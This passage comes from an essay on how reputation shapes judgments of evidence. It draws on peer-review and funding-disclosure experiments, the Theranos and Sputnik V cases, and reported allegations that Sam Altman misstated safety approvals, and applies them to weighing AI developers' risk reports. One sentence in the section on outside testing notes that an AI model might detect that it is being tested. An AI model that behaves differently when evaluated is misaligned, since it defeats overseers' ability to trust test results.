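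The percentages make the effect look larger than the change in any one reviewer's opinion. A moderate shift in opinion changes the most recommendations when the evidence leaves reviewers divided, and without a name they split almost evenly on whether to reject this paper. If their opinions followed a bell curve, Smith's name raised them by about 0.7 of a standard deviation and Inoua's lowered them by about 0.4. On the same assumption, if 95 percent of reviewers would reject a poor paper without a name, 83 percent would still reject it with Smith's name on it.

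In two further groups, the invitation named the author. Of those who replied, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. Reviewers who accepted despite seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than those who learned it later. Their leniency reduced his disadvantage relative to anonymous review enough that it was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. A developer's reputation may likewise affect who reads its safety evidence as well as what those readers conclude.

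The experiment used only one paper and one pair of names. The names may also suggest different national or ethnic backgrounds, so fame may not explain the whole gap. Nobody had an independent measure of the paper's quality, so the results can't show which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

### Conference reviewers with and without names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered many more papers, but its comparison was less controlled. WSDM is a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly split its reviewers into two groups. Single-blind reviewers could see the authors' names and employers, and double-blind reviewers could not. Each of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers from each group.

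The researchers used the masked reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality. They then tested whether, after accounting for quality, names helped predict the recommendations of reviewers who could see them. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company by 2.10. The company multiplier would raise a 30 percent chance of a positive review to 47 percent. The "top companies" were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook, at least two of which now develop advanced AI. The two groups' average scores hardly differed, which suggests that names changed which papers reviewers favoured more than how generous they were overall.

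A statistical objection weakens this result. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, pointed out that papers from top institutions may be better on average, and that two masked reviewers measure quality poorly. In the WSDM data, the scores of two masked reviewers of the same paper correlated at only about 0.38. An institution's name could therefore help predict the verdicts of reviewers who saw it, even if they ignored it, because it would reflect quality that the masked scores had missed. In simulations without bias, the WSDM method could falsely detect bias half the time or more, although it was meant to do so at most 5 percent of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that the WSDM finding was false. The objection does not apply to the Nobel experiment, where every reviewer read the same paper.

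Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names were more likely to choose papers from top universities and companies. Some of these reviewers may have been more sympathetic to the work from the start. But names appeared only on the reviewing website, not on the papers themselves, which may have made the effect smaller than usual.

Earlier experiments do not all agree. Tomkins and colleagues describe one by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers to masked or unmasked review at the *American Economic Review*. She found that masking made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. Reviewers for an orthopaedics journal judged an invented study more favourably when they could see that its supposed authors were two past presidents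 of the field's American academy.

In a notorious study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles by prestigious psychologists to the same journals, under invented names from invented institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names for comparison, and peer review is inconsistent even without such changes. When a major machine-learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers the first had accepted. Some of the eight rejections may therefore have had nothing to do with the names.

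Masking authors' names does not remove inconsistency in reviewers' judgments. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that unmasked reviews favoured papers with more senior coauthors. Masked and unmasked review agreed on only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions, partly because both kinds of review were noisy. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reported that masking reduced prestige bias less than its supporters might hope, and that masked reviewers disagreed with one another more.

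Greater disagreement among reviewers when names are hidden may not be a defect. Two reviewers who both defer to a famous name will agree even if neither has examined the paper closely. Hiding the name removes that agreement and shows how uncertain they were. The remedy is to use more reviewers. The WSDM researchers estimate that going from two masked reviewers to four would raise the reliability of the combined score from 0.50 to 0.63.

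### Doctors and industry funding

Doctors have a better reason than peer reviewers to care who paid for a drug trial, because they often read only its summary, while reviewers usually have the whole paper. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine three summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of each trial's method (high, medium or low) and whether the summary said it was funded by a large drug company, said it was funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or did not mention funding.

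Compared with a medium-quality trial, a high-quality one roughly tripled the odds that the doctors would be more willing to prescribe the drug. Naming a drug company as the funder cut those odds by about a third compared with no mention of funding, and by about half compared with NIH funding. It also lowered the doctors' ratings of the trial's rigour and their confidence in its results, whether the method was strong or weak.

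The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a reply on the journal's website, said the doctors were right to be sceptical. Even when a trial is large, randomised and blinded, a company can leave negative results unpublished, fail to report side effects, swap the main outcome for one that looks better, or compare its drug with a weak alternative. Even an eight-page article can't describe every such decision, and these doctors had only a summary.

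The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepted that such hidden problems could make the discount rational, but added that examples of misconduct by drug companies do not show how much more common it is in their trials than in others. So it is defensible that the doctors discounted company-funded trials, but this experiment cannot show whether they did so by the right amount. The lower ratings for rigour are more worrying. A doctor who marks down a trial's method because of its funder, and then marks down the result because of both, counts the same distrust twice.

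Two later experiments found no such discount. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials, all with conclusions favouring the drug. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one summary, which either gave no information about funding, named the funder, or named the funder and listed the authors' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw only the funder's name were 0.2 points more confident in the conclusions than doctors who saw no funding information. Those who saw both the funder's name and the authors' ties were 0.4 points less confident than doctors who saw neither. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the study to detect only large effects, and it remains possible that showing both lowers confidence by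 more than one point.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) emailed 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists a link to a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug, and 395 completed the survey. The trial's average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 with a note of industry funding and 4.76 without one. Yet when asked afterwards, the psychiatrists mostly agreed that company funding harms the validity of research. They did not apply this general suspicion to the trial they were rating. If the suspicion was correct, some discount for industry funding would have been reasonable, and its absence may have been a mistake.

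Differences in study design may explain the disagreement. According to NEJM, the American doctors knew that the experiment was about funding disclosures. Each of them also saw all three kinds of funding, so they could compare them. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and did not know what the researchers were testing. The Dutch study also used a made-up company, so the psychiatrists had no earlier scandal to remember.

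The Dutch experiment also varied whether the drug did better than an existing treatment. The psychiatrists rated the credibility of the disappointing result at 5.10 and the favourable one at 4.29. If they had trusted the disappointing result more because it went against the sponsor's interest, the difference should have been largest when a drug company had paid for the trial. It was just as large when the summary mentioned no company, so they seem to have distrusted good news in general.

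### Auditors and the overall impression of a client

Auditors, like reviewers of a risk report, check many particular figures after forming a view of the whole organisation. Many audit firms tell their staff to begin by assessing the client's business strategy and its risks. O'Donnell and Schultz (2005), in *The halo effect in business risk audits*, ran two laboratory experiments with experienced auditors to test whether that assessment affected their later work. The auditors examined accounts containing changes that did not fit what they knew about the client's operations.

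Auditors who had carried out a strategic assessment of the client were less likely than those who had not to raise their risk ratings for accounts with figures that did not fit. Auditors with a favourable view of the client's strategy were also less likely to do so than those with an unfavourable view. The researchers concluded that the auditors' overall impression of the client had made them more tolerant of such figures.

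A company's good strategy is a fair reason to expect fewer problems before examining its accounts, but not a good reason to ignore any that appear. If sales rise when the company's operations suggest they should fall, someone has to explain the difference, however well the company is run.

These auditors were responding to a client's strategy, and a chief executive's reputation may affect auditors differently. Another experiment did not find that auditors rated a client with a "superstar" chief executive as less risky than a client with an ordinary one. The result is weak evidence, because the scenario probably did not make the two executives different enough.

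### Human, AI and expert labels

Recent experiments have tested whether people judge the same text differently when they think a person, an expert or an AI system wrote it. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories, a task in which the source should not matter. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either no label or the same label on every comment, attributing it to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. Humans with AI assistance had in fact written all of the comments.

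The label made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84 out of 5, but a large difference to ratings of the fallacious ones. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label and 3.37 when the label said that a human had written them with AI assistance. Participants who thought a person had written the comments therefore rated sound ones only about half a point higher than fallacious ones, compared with about one and a half points for participants who saw no label.

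This was clearly an error, because the comment contained everything needed to find the fallacy and the participants had just read an introduction to fallacies. When the label named a human as the main author, they spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28, and were no less confident in their answers. The trusted label seems to have made them check less carefully. The AI label did not lower ratings compared with no label, so the participants showed undue trust in the human source but no sign of undue distrust of the AI.

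The researchers gave the same task to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant differences between labels after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models as a check on human readers. But the labels were generic, so the result can't show how a model would judge a report from its own developer or a rival.

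A text's style, as well as its label, can suggest where it came from. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote financial advice in three styles, keeping the facts, figures and recommendations the same, and showed it to 285 Americans with a correct label, a false label or no label. Even without labels, participants preferred the version in the style of a professional planner to the AI-style version on eight of ten measures. Correct labels added little. In a descriptive analysis, AI-style advice scored 0.47 of a standard deviation higher for overall quality with an expert's label than with no label.

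A label also works as intended only if people believe it. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave feedback from a single AI model to 148 people learning to code, and told 50 of them that a human teaching assistant had written it. Twenty-three of the 50 did not believe this. In an exploratory analysis, those 23 wrote simpler programs than learners who knew that their feedback came from an AI. When an experiment puts a false name on a document, the results may therefore reflect participants' suspicion of the experiment.

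### Applying the results to AI developers

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same safety evidence under different AI developers' names, or under one developer's name with different descriptions of its leaders. Conclusions about AI companies have to be drawn by analogy from experiments on finance papers, drug trials and company accounts.

These experiments are similar enough to judging a developer's safety evidence to rule out the idea that expertise protects people from being influenced by a name. The finance reviewers were published researchers in the field, and the name on the manuscript affected those with more citations at least as much as the others. The auditors were experienced too. The experiments also give reason to expect that a name can affect judgments about things a reader can see, such as whether a conclusion follows from the data. The evidence about journalists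 and regulators is much weaker, because none of these experiments tested them.

The effect sizes in these experiments do not carry over to risk reports. A risk report leaves out far more than a finance manuscript does, so readers could be justified in giving a developer's name more weight than reviewers should have given Smith's. The name could also do more harm, because the argument for a risk level depends heavily on judgment, and the Nobel experiment suggests that names have the most influence when competent readers disagree. An experiment on risk reports might find a larger source effect than any of these experiments did without showing how much of it was error.

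Fame is also a poor stand-in for the reputations of AI leaders. Most finance researchers who recognise Vernon Smith's name presumably respect him, whereas a well-known AI executive has both admirers and enemies. Suppose a developer's name leads half of readers to lower their estimate of a danger by six percentage points and the other half to raise it by six. The average source effect would be zero even though every reader's estimate had changed. The arms-control survey is closer to this situation than the peer-review studies are. In that survey, compared with a neutral name, the distrusted name changed opinion much more than the trusted name did. Researchers studying AI developers would need to ask participants what they think of the leaders, preferably well before showing them any evidence.

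Almost all of this research also concerns claims that something is good, such as a sound paper or an effective drug, so it offers little guide to how a name affects people's judgment of a developer's warning of danger. The Dutch psychiatrists found bad news more credible than good, but the bad news was that a drug had failed to beat its rival, which readers would be unlikely to take for advertising.

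## Theranos: reputation accepted in place of test results

Theranos was an American company that claimed to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Journalists, investors and a national pharmacy chain believed the claim for years, largely because of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the eminent people around her. Inspectors, researchers and courts later examined the company closely, so we can compare what people concluded at each stage with the evidence they had.

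### What outsiders had in 2014

In the *Fortune* article *This CEO is out for blood*, Parloff (2014) wrote that Theranos offered more than 200 common blood tests without a syringe, often for a quarter to a half of what independent laboratories charged. Investors had put in more than $400 million and valued the company at more than $9 billion. Theranos collected blood in 21 Walgreens pharmacies, and Walgreens planned to extend the service to a large share of its 8,200 stores.

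Theranos kept the workings of its tests a trade secret. Holmes would not explain the company's analysers or let anyone photograph them, and the company had published no validation studies in peer-reviewed journals, which the law did not require it to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews machines that manufacturers sell to laboratories, but Theranos used its machines only in its own laboratory. Other laboratories also ran some tests that the FDA had never reviewed, so the missing evidence had an innocent explanation.

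Readers had the reputations of the company's directors to go on instead of studies. The directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former defence secretary, two former senators and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a heart transplant surgeon, but the others were known for their work in government and the armed forces. Kissinger praised Holmes's iron will and said she was "like a monk" in her indifference to money, and Mattis admired her leadership. Both men could judge her character, but neither was in a position to know whether a cholesterol reading from a fingertip was correct.

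A few outsiders had seen some data. David Helfet, a senior orthopaedic surgeon in New York, first suspected "snake oil and mirrors" but changed his mind after reading validation studies that Theranos had sent him. The company had supplied the data and invited him to join its medical advisory board, so his support was less independent than it looked. Parloff saw studies too, and later admitted that he lacked the expertise to assess them.

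The most specific criticism in the article came from Richard Bender, an oncologist who advised Quest Diagnostics, a large rival. He said he did not know what Theranos was measuring or how. Readers had reason to be wary of a competitor's consultant, but they could confirm that the studies were missing. Holmes replied that peer-reviewed publication was unnecessary because her tests used "the same fundamental chemical methods" as existing ones. Readers needed no inside knowledge to see that this did not establish the company's main claim, which was that those methods worked on a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual amount of blood. Nobody outside the company could check that claim.

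People inside the company knew much more. McGinn (2022), in *Startup Ethics*, describes Tyler Shultz, a young biologist who worked on validating a syphilis test. The company's device, the Edison, detected 65 percent of the positive samples on one run and 80 percent on the next, but the company's validation report put the figure at 95 percent. By 2014 several employees had raised concerns about how the company operated, received no satisfactory answer, and resigned or lost their jobs.

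### One clearance read as many

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, drew attention to the missing studies early in 2015. Theranos had appeared in *Fortune*, *Forbes* and *The Wall Street Journal*, but *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) reports that a search for its name in the main index of biomedical papers found only two unrelated articles by its employees. Ioannidis objected that such secrecy "creates total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" (quoted in BioSpace, *JAMA Questions Theranos’s Approach to Science*), but he did not claim that the tests were inaccurate. He later told The Stanford Daily that the company's lawyers had tried to persuade him to withdraw or soften his criticism. Also in 2015, the laboratory specialists Eleftherios Diamandis and Mario Plebani objected that nobody had evaluated the system independently, according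 to Dark Daily (2015), a news service for laboratories.

On July 2, 2015, the FDA cleared one Theranos test, for antibodies to herpes simplex virus type 1. Parloff (2015), in *Disruptive diagnostics firm Theranos gets boost from FDA*, called the clearance "a strong endorsement of the integrity of its methods". Diagnostics World News' *Theranos Gets FDA Approval for Platform, Test* (2015) treated approval of the company's platform as more important than approval of the test. Newmarker (2015) wrote in another trade publication that the clearance strengthened the company's claim that finger-prick tests were the future.

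The FDA's decision was much narrower. Innolitics' *Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay* reproduces the FDA's summary. The FDA cleared the test, which gives a positive or negative result, for sexually active people and expectant mothers. In a study of 260 sexually active adults, it agreed with an established test for 95.1 percent of those who tested positive on the established test and 97.4 percent of those who tested negative. Results for 298 pregnant women were similar. It also agreed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on all 100 samples in a reference set.

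This was good evidence for one herpes test but little evidence for the rest of the menu. A cholesterol test has to produce an accurate number, which is harder than detecting whether an antibody is present. The herpes test was an immunoassay, a test that uses antibodies to detect a substance, and Holmes also wanted her machines to perform three other major types of blood test. She had sent the FDA data on more than 120 tests, but a company with only one good test could have obtained this clearance. Even Theranos wrote in its press release that the FDA had cleared its equipment "for use with this test method".

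Two specialists whom Parloff quoted limited their comments to what they knew. R. Bruce Williams of the College of American Pathologists accepted the herpes result but said the college could not comment on the company's technology because "we have not seen it". Ioannidis congratulated Theranos on seeking clearance but still asked it to publish its data and methods in full. The clearance was limited, and in September, after an FDA official took the view that the company's tiny blood container was an uncleared device, Theranos stopped using its own methods for every test except, at most, one.

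### How evidence replaced reputation

*Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou became suspicious because of how Holmes had explained her technology. The Baffler's *The Fabled and Enabled* traces his investigation to a string of empty technical phrases in a *New Yorker* profile of her. His article appeared on October 15, 2015. A former senior employee had told him that in December 2014 Theranos was running only about 15 tests on its own technology and the rest on ordinary commercial machines. Three other former employees broadly supported this.

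Readers could not check these anonymous sources, whom the company dismissed as disgruntled. Theranos could have answered them by saying how many tests it performed from finger-prick samples, but for a week it declined to do so. It then said that it had been performing more than 80, all but a few of them on its own technology. Readers could see that this was far fewer than the 200 in the *Fortune* cover story without deciding whether to trust Carreyrou's sources.

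In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) went back through his notes to find out how he had made the mistake. He had seen 214 tests on the company's menu and assumed that its own devices ran them all. He had also heard that some customers who came for a finger prick had blood drawn from the arm instead. When he asked why, Holmes said it helped the company handle the volume of samples. When he asked how needles could help, he was told only that this was close to a trade secret. He left these exchanges out of the article. He concluded that the company had misled him intentionally but that he was also at fault for not pressing harder.

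Unlike journalists, federal inspectors could demand the company's records. In September 2015 a former employee complained to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, and the agency sent inspectors to the company's California laboratory. They found five serious kinds of deficiency, and CMS declared that one of them, in blood-cell testing, put patients in immediate jeopardy. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* notes that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had deficiencies in that category.

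Theranos sent a long reply to the regulator, CMS, which rejected it in *Proposed Sanctions* (2016). Under CMS's rules, a credible reply has to come from a laboratory with a history of complying and correcting its mistakes, so reputation formally counts, but only as a record of conduct. The letter's detailed objections, however, concern the reply's contents. Theranos cited documents that were missing and repeatedly stated that "no patient impact is expected" without showing how it knew. It had also proposed to void patients' results from any period in which repeated measurements of the same control sample varied by more than 30 percent. McGinn gives 10 percent as the normal limit for a consistent test. Theranos eventually voided tens of thousands of results, and in July 2016 CMS barred it from running a laboratory.

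Meanwhile, researchers had compared Theranos with its competitors by becoming customers. Kidd, Schadt and Dudley (2016), in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, studied 60 volunteers in Phoenix, Arizona. Theranos, Quest and LabCorp each took the same 22 common measurements for every volunteer. Theranos used blood from a finger prick, while Quest and LabCorp, two established laboratories, drew it from the arm. According to MD+DI (2016), the companies did not know about the study.

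BioPharma Dive reports that 12.2 percent of the Theranos results fell outside the normal range, compared with 8.3 percent at LabCorp and 7.5 percent at Quest. Akst's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos* reports that the company's cholesterol results were about 9 percent lower on average. A difference of that size could affect a doctor's decision about treatment. Fifteen of the 22 measurements differed significantly, but that count covers all three companies, and LabCorp and Quest did not always agree with each other. The study could not establish each volunteer's true values, and it did not show fraud. It provided an outside comparison of the tests customers were buying, almost two years after the first Walgreens centre opened.

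In *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the SEC accused the company of telling investors that the US military used its devices in Afghanistan and that it would earn more than $100 million in 2014. The SEC said the military never deployed the devices and revenue was a little over $100,000. Holmes and Theranos settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts, all concerning investors. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), an appeals court upheld the conviction and an order that she and the company's former president pay $452 million in restitution.

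### Testing the warning signs against hindsight

The warning signs at Theranos look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Many sound companies keep secrets, recruit famous directors and publish little. Healthcare Dive describes a Stanford analysis of 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion. Twenty-two of them, or 47 percent, had no highly cited medical papers. These were 10 of the 18 that were still private start-ups and 12 of the 29 that had since been sold or gone public.

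We can use this figure to estimate how much the missing papers should have raised suspicion of fraud. Suppose the companies in the analysis were mostly sound, which nobody has shown, and every fraudulent company lacks such papers. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.47, or about 2.1. A reader who initially thought 2 percent of such companies were fraudulent should have raised that estimate to about 4 percent. That increase would justify asking for more evidence, but not accusing anyone of fraud.

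The famous board was an even weaker warning sign. Eminent directors may join a company because it is promising, and their lack of laboratory experience only made their support poor evidence about its tests. A long record does not rule out deception either, as Boeing and Volkswagen show. One prominent fact even counted in Theranos's favour, because Holmes had volunteered data to the FDA when the law did not require it, and many people would not expect that from someone hiding poor tests.

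Other signs would have better distinguished Theranos from sound companies that were also secretive. One was that it kept secrets with little commercial value. A company with a real invention has good reason to hide its chemistry, but a rival would learn little from the number of tests Theranos ran on its own machines. Parloff could have asked for that number in 2014. Theranos's refusal to give it in October 2015 was much stronger evidence of a problem than its refusal to show anyone the inside of an analyser.

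The needles were another useful warning sign, visible to any customer who needed one. They proved little on their own, since a sound company might also fall back on ordinary blood draws while it expanded, but it could have explained which tests needed them and why. Holmes's explanation did not make sense to the reporter who heard it, and his follow-up question got no answer.

The lack of an outside comparison was probably the most telling sign. Kidd and colleagues needed only 60 volunteers for theirs, and a company preparing to expand across the country could easily have paid for several such studies. If its tests worked, it would have gained a great deal by letting a respected laboratory run one and publish the findings. It could still have kept its machines secret, because the researchers needed only the test results.

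In 2014, these signs justified the verdict that Williams gave a year later, that people who had not seen the technology could not vouch for it, though even they would not have justified calling Theranos a fraud. That verdict does not depend on hindsight, because it would have been just as reasonable if the tests had turned out to work. Patients were already making medical decisions based on the results, which was a good reason to ask for proof before Theranos sold the tests more widely.

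### Sputnik V and the opposite error

Russia's Sputnik V vaccine against COVID-19 created the opposite temptation, to reject a claim because of who made it. President Vladimir Putin announced its authorisation in August 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies* notes that the results of the first two trials, with 38 participants each, came out three weeks later. The large phase 3 trial, which would test whether the vaccine prevented illness, began on September 7.

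People who distrusted the Russian government had an easy reason to dismiss the vaccine, but the size of the trials was enough to make doubt reasonable in August 2020. Trials with 76 people can show that a vaccine produces antibodies and has no common severe side effects, but not how well it prevents disease. Doubt would have been equally reasonable about a British or American vaccine at the same stage.

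The evidence changed in February 2021, when the medical journal *The Lancet* published interim phase 3 results, which *Mix-and-Match COVID-19 Vaccinations (Heterologous Boost)* summarises. The trial included 21,977 adults, of whom 16,501 received the vaccine and 5,476 a placebo. Efficacy was 91.6 percent, so vaccinated participants caught symptomatic COVID-19 at about a twelfth of the rate in the placebo group. Serious medical problems affected 45 people in the vaccine group (0.27 percent) and 23 in the placebo group (0.42 percent), and an independent monitoring committee linked none of them to the vaccine. Anyone whose doubts were unchanged by these results was probably judging the Russian government more than the vaccine.

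Doubts about the data remained after publication. *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes concerns about repeated patterns and possible duplication in the early trial data, which *The Lancet* had also published. Other scientists later wrote to the journal about discrepancies in the phase 3 figures and complained that they could not obtain the underlying data. Repeated values can be a coincidence in a small trial, and discrepancies can be clerical errors. Individual participants' records would have helped to show whether that was the case here. Without them, judgments of the results still depended partly on the honesty and competence of the Russian institute that ran the trial and the officials above it.

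Evidence from outside Russia partly answered the question. *Immune Evasive Effects of SARS-CoV-2 Variants to COVID-19 Emergency Used Vaccines* describes a study in Argentina in which blood from vaccinated people neutralised the original virus and the Alpha variant but worked less well against some other variants. Neither Putin's reputation nor the institute's could affect that result. The study made it very unlikely that the vaccine was worthless, but it could not confirm the 91.6 percent figure, because testing blood for antibodies does not directly measure how many people avoid illness.

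Results for similar vaccines could not confirm Sputnik V's efficacy figure either. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* gives overall efficacy as 70.4 percent for AstraZeneca's vaccine and 66.9 percent for Janssen's against moderate to severe disease. Sputnik V might have been more effective, since it used a different carrier virus for each dose to avoid immunity to the first. But the trials took place in different countries, with different variants circulating and different definitions of illness. A fair reader in 2021 could have believed that Sputnik V gave useful protection without being sure of the exact figure.

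### Where the comparison with AI developers holds

AI developers also keep important evidence private, and like Theranos, they have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Secrecy is more revealing when a developer withholds a fact that would help neither a rival nor an attacker, such as how many times it ran a test before publishing the result.

AI developers can also gain prestige from outside sources, such as a scientific prize or a government contract. Outside reviews can cause the same confusion as the clearance of Theranos's herpes test. METR reviewed separate sections of Anthropic's risk report, so a favourable conclusion about one section would not be an endorsement of the whole report or of the company's next model.

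The comparison is weaker for released AI models. Nobody could buy a Theranos analyser, and customers saw only their own results. Anyone can question a public model thousands of times, publish the answers and let others repeat the test. For models that companies use only internally, outsiders are closer to the position of Theranos's customers, or worse off, since they receive no results.

Outside testing is also more limited for AI models than for blood tests. Kidd and colleagues could detect a difference of a few percentage points with 60 volunteers, but a model might behave well in a million conversations and still do something catastrophic in rare circumstances. It might also detect that it is being tested. Outsiders can therefore check some claims about what a released model can do much more easily than a claim that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

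Unlike Theranos, AI developers sometimes publish findings that make them look bad, as Anthropic did with the gap in its biological weapons filters. But a company can admit several failures and still conceal a worse one. The Theranos case is also little help in judging a developer's warnings of danger, because Holmes only ever claimed that her product worked.

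## Deciding which facts about leaders matter

Press profiles of AI executives mix relevant and irrelevant facts for judging a company's safety claims. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation into whether people could trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes its description of Altman's $27 million house overlooking San Francisco Bay and its account of Microsoft releasing an early OpenAI system in India without first completing a safety review. Both passages may lower a reader's opinion of Altman, but only the one about the review helps in judging OpenAI's claims about its models.

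### Sorting one fact at a time

A reader can take each reported fact about a leader separately and ask which kind of claim it affects:

- Reported data: has the leader misstated results, figures or approvals, or pushed staff to do so?
- Omissions: has the leader kept bad news from people who should have had it, or volunteered it?
- Promises: has the leader done what he or she undertook to do?

Facts that affect none of these, such as wealth, party politics and charm, should not change how someone judges the safety evidence. Charm is still a reason for some caution. One technology executive told *The New Yorker* that Altman was "unbelievably persuasive", and if that is right, a listener's feeling that he is sincere is very weak evidence that he is. It is sensible to ask for the evidence in writing, without assuming that what he says is false.

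The reader then needs to know how well the fact is supported. A published document is better evidence than a witness, and a named witness is better than an anonymous one. A leader's denial counts for more if it is specific and others can check it. "I don't remember" doesn't refute the charge, although people do forget conversations from years ago. An admission confirms that something happened, but what it means may still be unclear.

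How much a fact about a leader matters also depends on how close the leader is to the claim. Altman does not run OpenAI's tests, so a fact about his honesty matters most for judging his own assurances. It is relevant to a score that his staff measured and published only if he could have influenced that score.

Rough numbers help keep adjustments in proportion. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that a company's statements of a certain kind are reliable. A small adjustment against the company might lower that to 73 percent, a moderate one to 57 and a large one to 40. Adjustments of the same sizes in its favour would raise it to 86, 92 and 96. (These correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 6.) The adjustment should be smaller when the facts are in doubt. If an allegation would justify a large adjustment, but the reader is only 75 percent sure that it is true, confidence should fall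 to about 50 percent, because 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. Another careful reader might choose different sizes, which does little harm as long as each reader uses the same scale for every company.

### The board's statement about Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors had dealt with him in person and must have known that accusing their own chief executive would hurt the company. Both are reasons to take the charge seriously. But they gave no examples, so nobody outside could tell whether he had hidden a failed safety test or a business meeting. At that point the statement justified only a small adjustment.

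Altman was back within days. Fortune (2024) reported that his staff had threatened to leave en masse and that the new board kept only one of the four directors who had removed him. His return does not prove that the charge was false, because the staff had not seen the directors' evidence. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that the directors did not even explain their reasons to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, when they asked her to take over.

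Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave examples in May 2024. Fortune (2024) listed her main allegations, which belong under different headings. She said that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning the board, an omission about a product rather than a danger. She said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund while claiming to have no financial interest in the company, which concerns his honesty about money. She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". A reader should follow up this last allegation because it is the closest to the subject of a risk report.

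Two directors who joined later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published a rebuttal. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* says they cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reportedly rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That does not contradict Toner, who had already told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). A chief executive can misinform directors about a safety process even if every model that went through it was harmless.

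### The claimed safety approvals

According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told Murati that, according to the legal department, a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the committee's review. OpenAI's head lawyer said he had not told Altman this. Mowshowitz thought skipping this review was reasonable and objected only to the false account of the lawyer's advice.

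These facts about Altman matter most for judging safety evidence, because an approval is part of that evidence. They are also fairly easy to check, since the people involved can be identified and committees usually keep records. Altman might have misunderstood what the committee had approved, but a second error of the same kind, again in favor of letting a product go ahead, makes an innocent mistake less likely. If both reports are true, they are a reason to put much less trust in his unsupported word that a safety review took place, but they should reduce trust far less in a test score that his staff publish with a description of the method.

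*The New Yorker* added many more incidents, drawn partly from two collections of documents. Ilya Sutskever, a director who voted to remove Altman, had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages. Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, kept notes on his dealings with Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The magazine acknowledged that no single document in either collection was conclusive.

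A large number of minor incidents is hard to weigh. Sutskever chose his seventy pages to show that Altman should not run the company, so readers can't use them to estimate how often Altman told colleagues the truth. Amodei now leads OpenAI's main rival. The sources also overlap, since Hagey's article drew on Sutskever's collection, and Toner's allegations appear in both her interviews and the *Journal*'s reporting.

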